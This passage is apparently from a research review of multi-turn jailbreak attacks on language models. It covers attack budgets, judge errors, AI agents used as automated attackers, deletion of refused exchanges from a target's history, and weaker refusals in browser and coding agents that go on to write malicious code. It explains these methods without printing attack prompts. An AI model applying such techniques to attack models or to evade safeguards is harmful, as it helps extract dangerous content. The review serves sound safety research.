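Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach and reduced the number of tries in existing attacks. They rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in one framework, ran them on the same 159 requests, and used the same model to write the attack messages. Two of the attacks were Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door. The other three were Chain of Attack, which adjusts its messages according to how closely the replies resemble the forbidden goal; ActorBreaker, which approaches the goal through people and things connected to it; and X-Teaming, in which several model instances plan and revise the attack together.

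With the generous budget, an attack could send up to 50 messages to the target model and use as many retries and alternative strategies as its original design included. With the small budget, it could send up to 10 messages and retry each turn up to three times, but could not start again after a failure. No conversation could run beyond five turns under either budget, so the larger one allowed more attempts but not longer conversations.

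The table gives percentage success rates on GPT-5, a 2025 model. "Own judge" means the scoring rule the attack normally uses. "All three" means three different scoring rules had to agree.

| Attack | 50 messages, own judge | 10 messages, own judge | 50 messages, all three | 10 messages, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
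| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Under the smaller budget, Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, and ActorBreaker lost more than half its successes. Crescendo hardly changed. The larger budget allowed it up to ten retries per turn instead of three, but it does not restart with a new plan. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming do restart, and can try up to five and ten plans respectively. More retries within a conversation add little, while new conversations can add a lot, which fits the weak effect of repetition in the *SoK* experiment. The two budgets also differ in how many messages and retries they allow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarts.

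Restarts also helped ActorBreaker less than independent attempts would have. A single plan succeeded on 15.1% of requests. If five plans each had that chance independently on every request, at least one would succeed on 56%. The measured rate with five plans was 35.2%, because many requests that failed with one plan also failed with the others. *SoK* reports a similar pattern for ActorAttack, a closely related method. Its success rate rose as the number of alternative paths went from one to five, then began to level off. Removing the chain of reasoning steps that led up to the request, while keeping the number of paths the same, cut success substantially.

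Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between the attacks and allowed each combination 20 messages. On GPT-4o, the part that writes the messages made the most difference, while the rules for rewording a failed message and for deciding when to retry or restart had smaller effects.

### Extra attempts also multiply the judge's mistakes

The choice of judge changed the results even more than the budget did. On GPT-4o, with the generous budget, Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 86.8% of requests according to its own judge and 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Chain of Attack fell from 92.5% to 49.1%. On GPT-5, Crescendo had the lowest success rate of the five attacks under the original conditions and the second highest after both controls. Foot-in-the-Door went from the second highest rate to the lowest.

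A judge's mistakes inflate the success rate more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successful jailbreaks, independently each time. The chance of at least one false success is 18% over 10 replies and 64% over 50. An attack normally stops at the first reply its judge accepts, so a false success becomes the final result. A lenient judge and many attempts can therefore produce a high measured success rate even against a model that refuses every time.

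The stricter figure can understate how often attacks could succeed. A mistake by any one of the three judges is enough to reject a genuine success, and an attack that stopped early on a false success might have gone on to a real one. All three judges were also the same model, GPT-4o, with different instructions, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be from independent judges.

Still, strictness alone does not seem to explain the result for Foot-in-the-Door. Chain of Attack's judge is also lenient, and the two judges gave similar results for most attacks. But on Foot-in-the-Door conversations, Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges built for one attack may overfit to it.

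The escalation test used Foot-in-the-Door. *SoK* used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the attack's own judge, with the same instructions from the public benchmark JailbreakBench for direct, repeated and escalated requests. The inflation that Zhang and colleagues found therefore doesn't directly apply to this test, and the drop to 17.6% is no reason to replace the 71% with a smaller number. The two studies also used different requests, attacker models and turn limits.

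Even a shared judge can favour one side. Escalation produces many replies that discuss the subject in detail without necessarily fulfilling the request, and a judge is more likely to mistake one of these for a success than to misread the refusals that plain repetition mostly produces. Escalation probably does work better than repetition, since errors would have to be very common to explain the whole 53-point gap. The size of the gap will remain much less certain until several judges have scored the same conversations.

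### How much of the conversation a successful attack still needs

Controlled budgets show how many tries it takes to find a successful attack, but not how many of that attack's turns are still needed once it has been found. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) measured this by replaying successful attacks without their opening messages.

They took the last k attacker messages, word for word, and sent them in a new conversation. The target model wrote new replies, so nothing from its earlier side of the dialogue remained. If the shortened sequence reached the original score, the missing messages were no longer necessary. The effective horizon is the length of the shortest sequence that passes this test:

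H_eff = min { k : v_(j,k) ≥ v_j − ε }, for k from 1 to j

Here j is the turn whose result the researchers want to recover, v_j is the judge's score at that turn in the original attack, v_(j,k) is the score after replaying the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop in score they accept. Dividing H_eff by j makes attacks of different lengths comparable. A ratio of 1 means that the replay had to include every message.

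In one five-turn attack, the judge's scores were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. The last message alone scored 4 in a new conversation, which was too low to count as a success. The last two messages together scored 5. The effective horizon was therefore 2 turns, and its ratio to the full attack length was 2/5, or 0.4.

The main experiment tested two attacks on up to 200 harmful requests each. X-Teaming targeted Llama 3.3 70B, and TROJail, which trains its own attacker model, targeted Llama 3.1 8B. For successful attacks of three or more turns, the average ratio was about 0.5 to 0.6, meaning that about half the messages were enough once the attacker had them. Because few X-Teaming attacks succeeded at the fifth turn, the researchers repeated that test with 1,500 requests and obtained 111 successes, with an average ratio of 0.512.

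Two-turn attacks are easier to interpret because their ratio can only be 0.5 or 1. Averages of 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail mean that the final message worked alone in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively, even though these attacks counted as multi-turn.

The removed turns may still have been necessary to find the later ones. An attacker who writes a fourth message after reading three replies can use what they showed about the model's limits, and the message's wording still reflects that knowledge after the earlier turns are removed. A short effective horizon therefore does not mean that an attacker could have started with the last two messages. Wei and colleagues explicitly distinguish recovering an attack from discovering it.

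Chance can distort this measurement, as it can with other repeated attempts. Each replay is a new attempt with some randomness in the reply, and the horizon is based on the shortest sequence that passes. A lucky reply to a short sequence can make the horizon look shorter than it would if the researchers required reliable success. An unlucky reply can make it look longer, and the horizon is undefined if no replay passes. Wei and colleagues say that replaying each sequence several times would give more reliable estimates. The result also depends on the judge, as all these scores do.

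They then tested whether the unneeded history does any harm by giving failed attacks on six models five more turns. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming had succeeded on 13.8% of 159 requests in its first five turns, and continuing the failed conversations raised the total to 22.0%. Returning instead to the most promising point, with only the history needed to recover it, raised the total to 33.9%.

Under the repeated-attempts formula, ignoring the first conversation and running the whole five-turn attack again would have brought the total to at most about 26%. Continuing the conversation fell below that ceiling. The informed restart exceeded it, so the attacker had apparently learned something useful from the failed attempt. The informed restart also used slightly fewer queries than continuing (18.2 per request against 18.7), so extra queries don't explain its advantage.

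GPT-5.6 Luna was the most favourable case for X-Teaming. On the other five models, the informed restart ended close to the ceiling or below it. For ActorBreaker, informed restarts needed 8.6 queries on average instead of 6.1, so some of that attack's improvement may come from the extra attempts.

### The same messages in a single prompt

An attack that depends on conversation should weaken when all its messages are combined into one prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough*, using the 537 successful dialogues that Li, Han and colleagues had collected from human red teamers. They sent each dialogue to four models one message at a time, then sent the same user messages in a single prompt, without the model's replies, using three fixed layouts.

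The table shows the success rates in per cent. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Target model | Dialogue | Single prompt, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts for each dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 17.5 points over dialogue, comes from the last column for GPT-4o, where the single prompt gets three tries and the dialogue gets one. With a single layout, the largest gain is 14.3 points. On Llama 3 70B, each layout on its own did worse than the dialogue, and single prompts did better only when the best of the three results was counted, so their apparent advantage there comes entirely from extra attempts. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker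 may not be able to pick the best layout every time.

Even without the extra tries, single prompts did nearly as well as the dialogues or better. The comparison may slightly favor single prompts, because the judge scored only the final reply in a dialogue, whereas the reply to a single prompt could answer all the messages at once and so contain more harmful material. The dialogues were also fixed scripts written for other models, and they could not adapt to the replies.

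The results change for some models when only replies with the maximum harm score count as successes. By that measure, Ha and colleagues found that dialogue succeeded on 31.7% of attempts against GPT-4o mini, while the three layouts succeeded on 15.6% to 22.9%. Against GPT-4o, dialogue succeeded on 39.3% of attempts, which was within the layouts' range. Conversation may therefore help an attacker get a more complete answer even when it does little to prevent a refusal.

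As with the effective horizon, these experiments start from messages that people had already found through conversation. They show that an attacker can often repeat a multi-turn attack in one prompt, but they did not measure how difficult it would be to write that prompt from scratch.

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine et al., 2024) avoided this problem by using attacks that could be sent as one message or several. Each attack disguised a harmful request by substituting words and supplying a key. For the multi-turn version, the researchers split the same text into short messages, with the actual instruction only in the last. This added turns but no further requests for the forbidden answer, so the comparison largely removes the effect of extra attempts. It also removes the effect of adaptation, since nobody changed the messages in response to the model.

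Across eight models from 2024 or earlier, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time as a single message and 24.1% as a series of messages. The average difference is small, but results varied widely between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as a series and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, 33.3% of the successful attacks worked only as a single message, and none worked only as a series.

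One reason for the difference is that some models understood the disguised request less often when it arrived in pieces. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single messages and 16.7% of the series. Among attacks that the models understood, the average success rates were 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for series. This comparison is less controlled because the models did not understand exactly the same attacks in both formats.

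Chance probably also accounts for part of the disagreement between formats. Gibbs and colleagues labelled 382 cases by hand and ran each prompt only once per format. If every attack has a 50% chance of success in each format, about two-thirds of the attacks that succeed at all will succeed in only one, even though the format makes no difference. Chance does not explain why the imbalance on Claude 3 Opus runs so strongly in one direction, but those percentages may be based on as few as a dozen successes. The researchers call for a larger test with repeated runs.

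### What the results support together

A multi-turn attack may be partly a search. The attacker tries messages, reads the replies, abandons what fails and keeps what works. This can take dozens of messages, most of which are no longer needed once the attacker has a working sequence. A search would explain why attacks succeed much less often when they can't restart, why half of a successful conversation can often be removed, and why its messages can still work in a single prompt. Repeating the same request adds little because it doesn't produce better messages.

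Under that account, the conversation itself can still contribute to the success. In Wei and colleagues' longer attacks, the last message alone was often not enough, and on Llama 3 the order of the preliminary questions mattered even when the number of turns was the same. These results agree with the earlier deletion experiments, in which removing the history eliminated some of the success but left most of it. There is less evidence that merely spreading a request over several turns defeats safety training, since doing so with identical content gained only three points on average.

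None of these experiments settles how much better escalation works than starting over. To find out, researchers would need to test fresh direct requests, repeated requests and escalating conversations with the same number of calls to the target model, and have several judges score every reply. The *SoK* comparison did not include fresh restarts, and Zhang and colleagues compared multi-turn attacks only with each other.

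Until someone runs that test, a high multi-turn success rate is good evidence that a patient attacker can get through, but it doesn't reliably show whether the attack exploits a new flaw or just searches harder for an old one. The answer also affects how far the result applies to other attackers. A person typing by hand may give up after ten messages, in which case a rate measured with fifty overstates the risk from that person. The same rate may understate the risk from an attacker who can send thousands.

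## When the attacker is an AI agent

An attacker who sends thousands of messages is almost certainly using a program. The human red teamers in Li, Han and colleagues' study needed about a quarter of an hour for each success, and also spent time on attempts that failed. A program that runs the same loop can continue after the tenth refusal as easily as after the first, work on hundreds of requests at once, and cost little more than the model calls. Automation clearly replaces a person's patience and time, but it is harder to establish how far it replaces a red teamer's skill.

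### What an attacker agent does

PAIR, from 2023, was an early version of the loop, in which one language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024, since extended to 2026) reports that PAIR often needed fewer than 20 queries to jailbreak the target. The survey now lists attacks by autonomous agents as a separate family.

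PAIR is a conversation only from the attacker's side. The target receives each revised prompt without the earlier ones, as Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) point out in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*. Agents that carry out multi-turn jailbreaks let the target's history build up as well, and they take over most of what a human red teamer does:

| Function | Human red teamer | Attacker agent |
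|---|---|---|
| Plan | Thinks of an approach | A model proposes one or more strategies |
| Write | Types the next message | A model drafts it from the plan and the last reply |
| Score | Judges whether the reply came closer to the goal | The same model or another one gives the reply a score |
| Retry | Rewords a message that failed | A model rewrites it, sometimes after the program deletes the failed exchange |
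| Restart | Opens a new chat | The program opens one or many, in sequence or in parallel |
| Remember | Recalls what failed and what worked | The program stores notes outside the conversation |

The last function lets an agent learn from earlier attempts. With notes, it can avoid an approach that failed in an earlier conversation, or reuse one that worked on a different request. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an attacker that turns its earlier attempts into reusable skills. In tests against target models running as agents, no single attack technique worked on every target, and the system did better than two earlier automated methods in most settings.

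### Four reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues tested how well an attacker agent works with very little scaffolding. As attackers, they used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before replying: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker received written instructions and a harmful goal, then talked to a target for ten turns with no further human involvement. Testing every attacker on nine targets and 70 requests produced 2,520 conversations and 25,200 messages. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

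The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests received a 5 at least once across the 36 pairings of attacker and target. It is not the chance of breaking a particular model. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, containing 360 replies in total. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, a chance of 9.4% would be enough to produce the headline figure. The share of single replies that received a 5 ranged from 2.31% on drug requests to 7.89% on cybercrime.

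The results by target are more useful. For each target, the table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one of the four attackers obtained a score of 5, with 95% confidence intervals from Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's 2025 preprint.

| Target model | Success rate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86 | 0.8–9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86 | 23.0–44.5 |
| o4-mini | 34.29 | 24.3–46.0 |
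| GPT-4o | 61.43 | 49.7–72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43 | 59.9–80.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43 | 59.9–80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00 | 80.8–95.1 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The other two targets were Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a score of 5 from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87.14%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71.43% and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen3 often told the target which tactics it was about to use, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

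Two control experiments tested whether the method was responsible for the results. When the researchers made the requests directly, even the weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring answer only 4.28% of the time. But a direct request gets one reply, while each target produced 40 replies per request in the main experiment, so the comparison can't separate the effect of persuasion from that of extra attempts.

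In the other control, the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model given the same instructions. Only four of 900 replies scored a 5. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. That seems too strong, because they tried only one non-reasoning attacker, on a subset of the requests, and its average harm score of 0.885 was higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B with reasoning.

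The attackers' instructions also suggested persuasive strategies and ways to deal with refusals, and the researchers had refined the wording through extensive pretesting. With only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers did not seem able to succeed. They mostly used the strategies they had been given and added little of their own. Human skill still mattered, but people only had to apply it once, when writing the instructions, which the models then used in 2,520 conversations. This kind of automation probably lowers the barrier to jailbreaking mainly by letting people without that skill use the same instructions.

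### Results on newer models

Recent success rates for X-Teaming, the attack run by several model instances together, come from the test in which Wei and colleagues gave failed attacks five more turns. The attacker model was Qwen2.5 32B and the judge was GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the percentage of failed conversations that succeeded after the extension.

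| Target model | Success by turn 5 | Success by turn 10 | Failures that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 90.6 | 52 |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.9 | 81.1 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 54.7 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 23.9 | 34.0 | 13 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1 | 18.2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 22.0 | 10 |

The extra turns added 8.2 points against GPT-5.6 Luna and 10.1 against Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. Far fewer attacks had failed against Llama before the extra turns, and about half of those then succeeded, compared with a tenth against Luna. This simple kind of persistence therefore helps most against targets that were already weak.

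Automated attacks succeed even less often against Anthropic's recent models, although these attacks refine single prompts instead of building a conversation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence) tested 7,826 harmful requests. The strongest method was TAP, which explores several versions of a prompt at once and drops the unpromising ones. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Most successes came within one or two rounds of refinement.

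A low rate can produce many successes when the attempts are automated. The 5.0% rate for Fable 5 represents 393 harmful answers, obtained with no human expert involved.

### What memory of failures adds

In an ordinary chat, the attacker and the target share the same history, so a refusal that teaches the attacker something also makes the target more likely to refuse again. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that remembers refusals the target no longer sees. When a judge model decides that a message has made no progress, the attacker's program deletes that exchange from the target's history, which it can do because it supplies that history. A separate model briefly summarizes what the attacker tried and why it failed, and the attacker reads this summary before its next attempt.

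The researchers removed parts of this design in turn. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one of five runs succeeded, averaged over tests on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o.

| Version of the attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Deletes failures and keeps a summary of them | 51.1 |
| Deletes failures and passes on the judge's explanation, with no summary | 48.3 |
| Deletes failures and keeps no record of them | 36.1 |
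| Keeps the summary but deletes nothing | 35.6 |

Remembering failures raised the success rate by 12 to 15 points over deleting them without a record. Memory and deletion seem to help only when combined, since removing either one gave nearly the same result. The summary's small advantage over the judge's plain explanation means little, because the test on Llama had only 15 tasks and a single task changes the average by more than three points.

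On HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, one run of the full system succeeded 24.4% of the time, while the best of three older methods reached 15.6% with five runs. Extra queries don't explain the difference, because each run could send at most 20 messages to the target, including retries. The attacker models and all six targets are from 2024, so the size of the effect on current models is uncertain.

Two other papers report similar results. *AJAR* (2026), a framework for running such attacks, reports that removing failed attempts from the target's view helped the attacker mainly on harder requests, such as those about cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an attacker to use the same number of queries on one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The attacker either made independent attempts and submitted the best, or made attempts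 in sequence and saw the result of each before writing the next. The sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

The attacker in that test tried to make the model break its operator's instructions. The target started afresh on each attempt, so only the attacker could learn from earlier ones. This is good evidence that feedback helps an attacker more than repetition does, at least when the attacker sees as much as this one did. OpenAI's testing tool can return the target's full working and judges' comments, which an outsider would rarely get.

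### The capability gap

If attacker agents improve along with language models, it matters whether targets improve faster. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests. They used PAIR, TAP, PAP (a persuasion method) and Crescendo, the only multi-turn attack of the four. For each pair, they took the best result of any attack, with up to 25 attempts per request.

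They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For most targets, a straight line relates the gap to the logit of the attack success rate (ASR). The median line across targets is

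logit(ASR) = 1.73·δ − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is 0 and the formula predicts a success rate of 31%. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, δ is −0.98 and the predicted rate falls to 8%. With the scores reversed, it rises to 71%. On this evidence, people and older models will become less effective against new targets, while each stronger open-weight model makes existing systems easier to attack.

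The pattern also held for closed models that Panfilov and colleagues had kept out of the fit, so it does more than describe the fitted data. But it is still a correlation, and more capable targets are usually newer, so their developers have had longer to improve safety training. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, probably because of unusually strict safety training, so robustness does not depend on capability alone.

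The attacker's score is an imperfect guide too. Novikova and colleagues found that a small attacker with memory of its failures often beat a larger one using an older method. The small attacker succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, compared with 15.6% for the best of the larger attackers, although the larger one did better on a second, smaller set of tasks. X-Teaming's 46.5% success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash came from an attacker model released in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp drop in success once the target becomes more capable than the attacker.

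Specialised training can widen the difference further. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to attack other models, mostly through prompt injection, using as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. With the same number of queries, GPT-Red succeeded in more test scenarios than GPT-5.5 did. Few attackers could afford such training. Panfilov and colleagues also note that attacker models trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. Wallace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training GPT-Red against many targets, and report that it also worked on models it had not trained against.

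With equal numbers of queries, the multi-turn attack Crescendo did worse overall than PAIR and TAP, which refine a single prompt, but better against the more robust targets. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. Multi-turn attacks may therefore need a more capable attacker model than attacks that rewrite a single prompt.

### The cost of a success

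If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average. The expected cost per success is therefore

c / p

The figures in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Attacker | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person typing by hand | $15.00 | 50% | $30 |
| Agent | $0.60 | 5% | $12 |
| Agent, with a person checking apparent successes | $1.60 | 5% | $32 |

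In the second row, the agent succeeds a tenth as often as the person but costs less than half as much per success, so a low success rate is weak protection if attempts are cheap enough.

The third row accounts for the agent's mistakes. Suppose it reports success in 20% of runs but succeeds in only 5%, and a person spends $5 checking each reported success. This adds an average of $1 to every run, making the agent slightly more expensive than the person. For some goals, checking is almost free. An agent that wants the online shop's discount code can try each candidate at the checkout, so automation would help an attacker more there than with chemistry instructions, which only an expert can assess.

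Like the formula for repeated attempts, this formula is misleading when some requests are much harder than others. The first successes usually take the least effort. In Wei and colleagues' test on GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming needed about seven conversations per success in its first five turns. Among the failed conversations it continued, it needed about ten or eleven per success.

Few cost figures have been published. He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, report that a commercial coding agent built working jailbreak programs for about $3 each and did not refuse in any of five runs. That figure excludes the cost of running the attack, which at scale can be too expensive for a research team. Franco abandoned a PAIR campaign against Fable 5.1 because of the expense.

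### What can still stop an attacker agent

An attacker model may itself refuse. DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew once it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, citing ethical or safety concerns. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking, whereas Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for more detail. Researchers usually avoid this by using an attacker that won't refuse. Franco ran uncensored open-weight models on local machines, and Panfilov and colleagues retrained theirs to remove refusals. Anyone able to run such a model can do the same, so refusals mainly hinder attackers who depend on a commercial service.

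Providers can also disrupt an attacking agent by banning its account. Attack success rates leave out this kind of response because they count only what the target model writes. Each attacker in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment sent 6,300 messages and received between 801 refusals (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 2,003 (Qwen3 235B). A provider that counted refusals per account could easily have noticed this. Attackers can open new accounts, but each one adds to the cost of a run, and a ban may interrupt an attack before the agent's memory has become useful.

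Agents are also poor at judging their own progress. Novikova and colleagues checked whether their judge's score, from 0 to 100, predicted success later in the same conversation. The score was only weakly predictive on HarmBench and no better than chance on the other set of tasks. A score above 20 indicated that the target had begun to engage, but higher scores added little information. Conversations that reached 80 or more without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. This was partly because the program normally kept a new message only if it beat the best score so far, and almost no message could do that after a very high score.

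False successes are at least as serious. Franco had five judge models from different companies re-examine every answer that the attack's own scorer had flagged as a success, and required four of them to agree. They confirmed 15.5% of the flagged answers for PAIR against Opus 4.8 and 93.8% for TAP against Fable 5.1. An attacker can't know in advance whether most of the flagged answers will be real successes. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge helped an agent pick out the prompt that had worked, but didn't help it write better prompts. Picking correctly matters much more to an attacker who must choose one reply to act on than to a researcher who scores every reply afterwards.

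Even a confirmed jailbreak may yield instructions that don't work. Hagendorff and colleagues found that their judges agreed closely with human ratings on 100 replies, but the human raters were the paper's three authors, and they rated how harmful a reply looked. They could not check whether most of the instructions would work, and they acknowledge that some may be invented. The results also depend on the scale used. When they applied a more lenient one to the replies obtained by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%. Wrong instructions hinder a novice more than an expert, who could spot the errors but also needs the agent less.

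## What changes when the target model runs inside an agent

Researchers test whether a model refuses less often inside an agent by giving it harmful tasks with and without the scaffold. In most of these comparisons, the model refused less often with the scaffold, but the drop in refusal rate ranged from a few percentage points to more than 60, and in some results the model refused more often.

### The same requests in a chat window and in a browser

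The best-known comparison dates from 2024. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser. Each task has a chat version and a browser version. For example, the chat version might ask for a deceptive email, while the browser version asks the agent to write it on a webmail page and send it to a given address. Most tasks ran on imitation websites so that nothing reached real users. The scaffold was OpenHands, an open-source agent framework. An attack counted as a success if the model or agent attempted the task, even if it caused no harm.

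Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The agent built on GPT-4 Turbo attempted 67%, while agents built on six other models attempted between 10% and 25%. Refusals fell least for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o's increase was therefore extreme even in 2024, and all eight models are now out of date.

Two checks ruled out simple explanations. Placing a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests raised the success rate only for Gemini 1.5, and giving the models tools in an ordinary chat made little difference. Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training had rarely covered the kind of input a browser agent receives, but they did not test this directly.

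Extra attempts may explain part of the gap, because the chatbot gave one reply while the agent could take up to ten steps in the team's jailbreak tests. In some runs the agent refused several times in a row and then began the task anyway. A chat test would have ended at the first refusal. As a rough ceiling, if each of ten replies had a 12% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful 72% of the time. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the agent's input from that of its extra chances to comply.

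Jailbreaks written for chatbots also worked on the agents. When the team reworded the requests an agent had refused, the total rose to 98 tasks for GPT-4o and 63 for o1-preview.

### Adding the parts one at a time

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, tried to find out which parts of the scaffold matter. They started with GPT-4o alone and added the components of an OpenHands web agent in stages. They ran each of ten harmful requests three times, so every percentage in the study comes from 30 runs of one version of GPT-4o.

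In the headline result, the web agent did not refuse at any point in 46.6% of runs, compared with 0% for the standalone model. The agent completed the harmful task in 33.3% of runs. The table converts the main results to runs out of 30.

| Setup | Clear refusals | Harmful plans | Harm completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 | 0 | – |
| User's goal also placed in the system prompt | 28 | 2 | – |
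| The same, with actions chosen one step at a time | 22 | 8 | – |
| The same, with event history and a browser (full web agent) | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Full web agent, without paraphrasing the goal | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Full web agent, on real websites | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Many agents copy the user's goal into the system prompt so that the model keeps following it during a long task. Chiang and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely included harmful user requests in the system prompt. When the goal was only in the user's message, the model refused all 30 times, even when it had a list of browser actions and chose them one by one. When the goal was also in the system prompt, choosing actions one by one reduced clear refusals from 28 to 22, while planning the whole sequence in advance reduced them to 25. A model that chooses only the next click may not connect it with the task's harmful purpose.

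Adding the browser and the history of actions and pages reduced clear refusals to 16. The full agent also paraphrased the user's goal before passing it to the model, which could make a harmful request sound milder. Removing the paraphrase restored four refusals but did not change the number of completed harmful tasks.

Refusals and harm need separate counts, as the test on real websites shows. Clear refusals fell from 16 on imitation websites to 3 on real ones, but completed harmful tasks also fell, from ten to one, because the agent struggled with the more complicated pages. Imitation websites may therefore make agents look more cautious and more capable than they would be on the open web. A more capable agent could presumably handle the complicated pages.

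The sample is too small to rank the components. Each stage changed the number of clear refusals by two to six runs, which could be chance, especially as three runs of the same request tend to give the same result. The total fall from 30 to 16 clear refusals is harder to explain by chance. The effect of each component also depends on which ones the researchers had already added, as the result for step-by-step actions shows.

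### From compliance to code that runs

Coding agents allow a stricter test, because researchers can run the program an agent produces. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, built JAWS-Bench for this purpose. It places an agent in one of three workspaces:

- an empty one, where the agent has to write a malicious program from a text request (182 requests)
- one with a single unfinished malicious file, which the agent has to complete (100 tasks)
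- one with a malicious project spread over several files, from which the researchers removed the body of one function (180 tasks).

The main tests used OpenHands and allowed up to 100 steps per task. Judges then checked, in four stages, whether the agent complied, the result was harmful, the code had no syntax errors, and the code ran to the end in a sandbox without an error. The stages were cumulative, so an output that failed one could not count at a later one. Every percentage is a share of all the tasks in that workspace.

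The table gives averages for the six models that worked in all three workspaces. The paper's own averages for the empty workspace differ slightly because they include a seventh model.

| Workspace | Complied | Also harmful | Also free of syntax errors | Also ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 56.2 | 54.3 | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| One file | 77.7 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| Several files | 84.0 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 31.3 |

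Measured by harmful content alone, attacks succeeded at similar rates in one-file and multi-file workspaces, at 71% and 74%. But only 4% of the one-file tasks produced harmful code that ran, compared with 31% of the multi-file tasks. In about half of the one-file runs, the agent tried and failed at least once to replace the placeholder, and in about 11% it never fixed the problem. Other failures came from missing imports and entry points, much of which the multi-file workspaces already contained.

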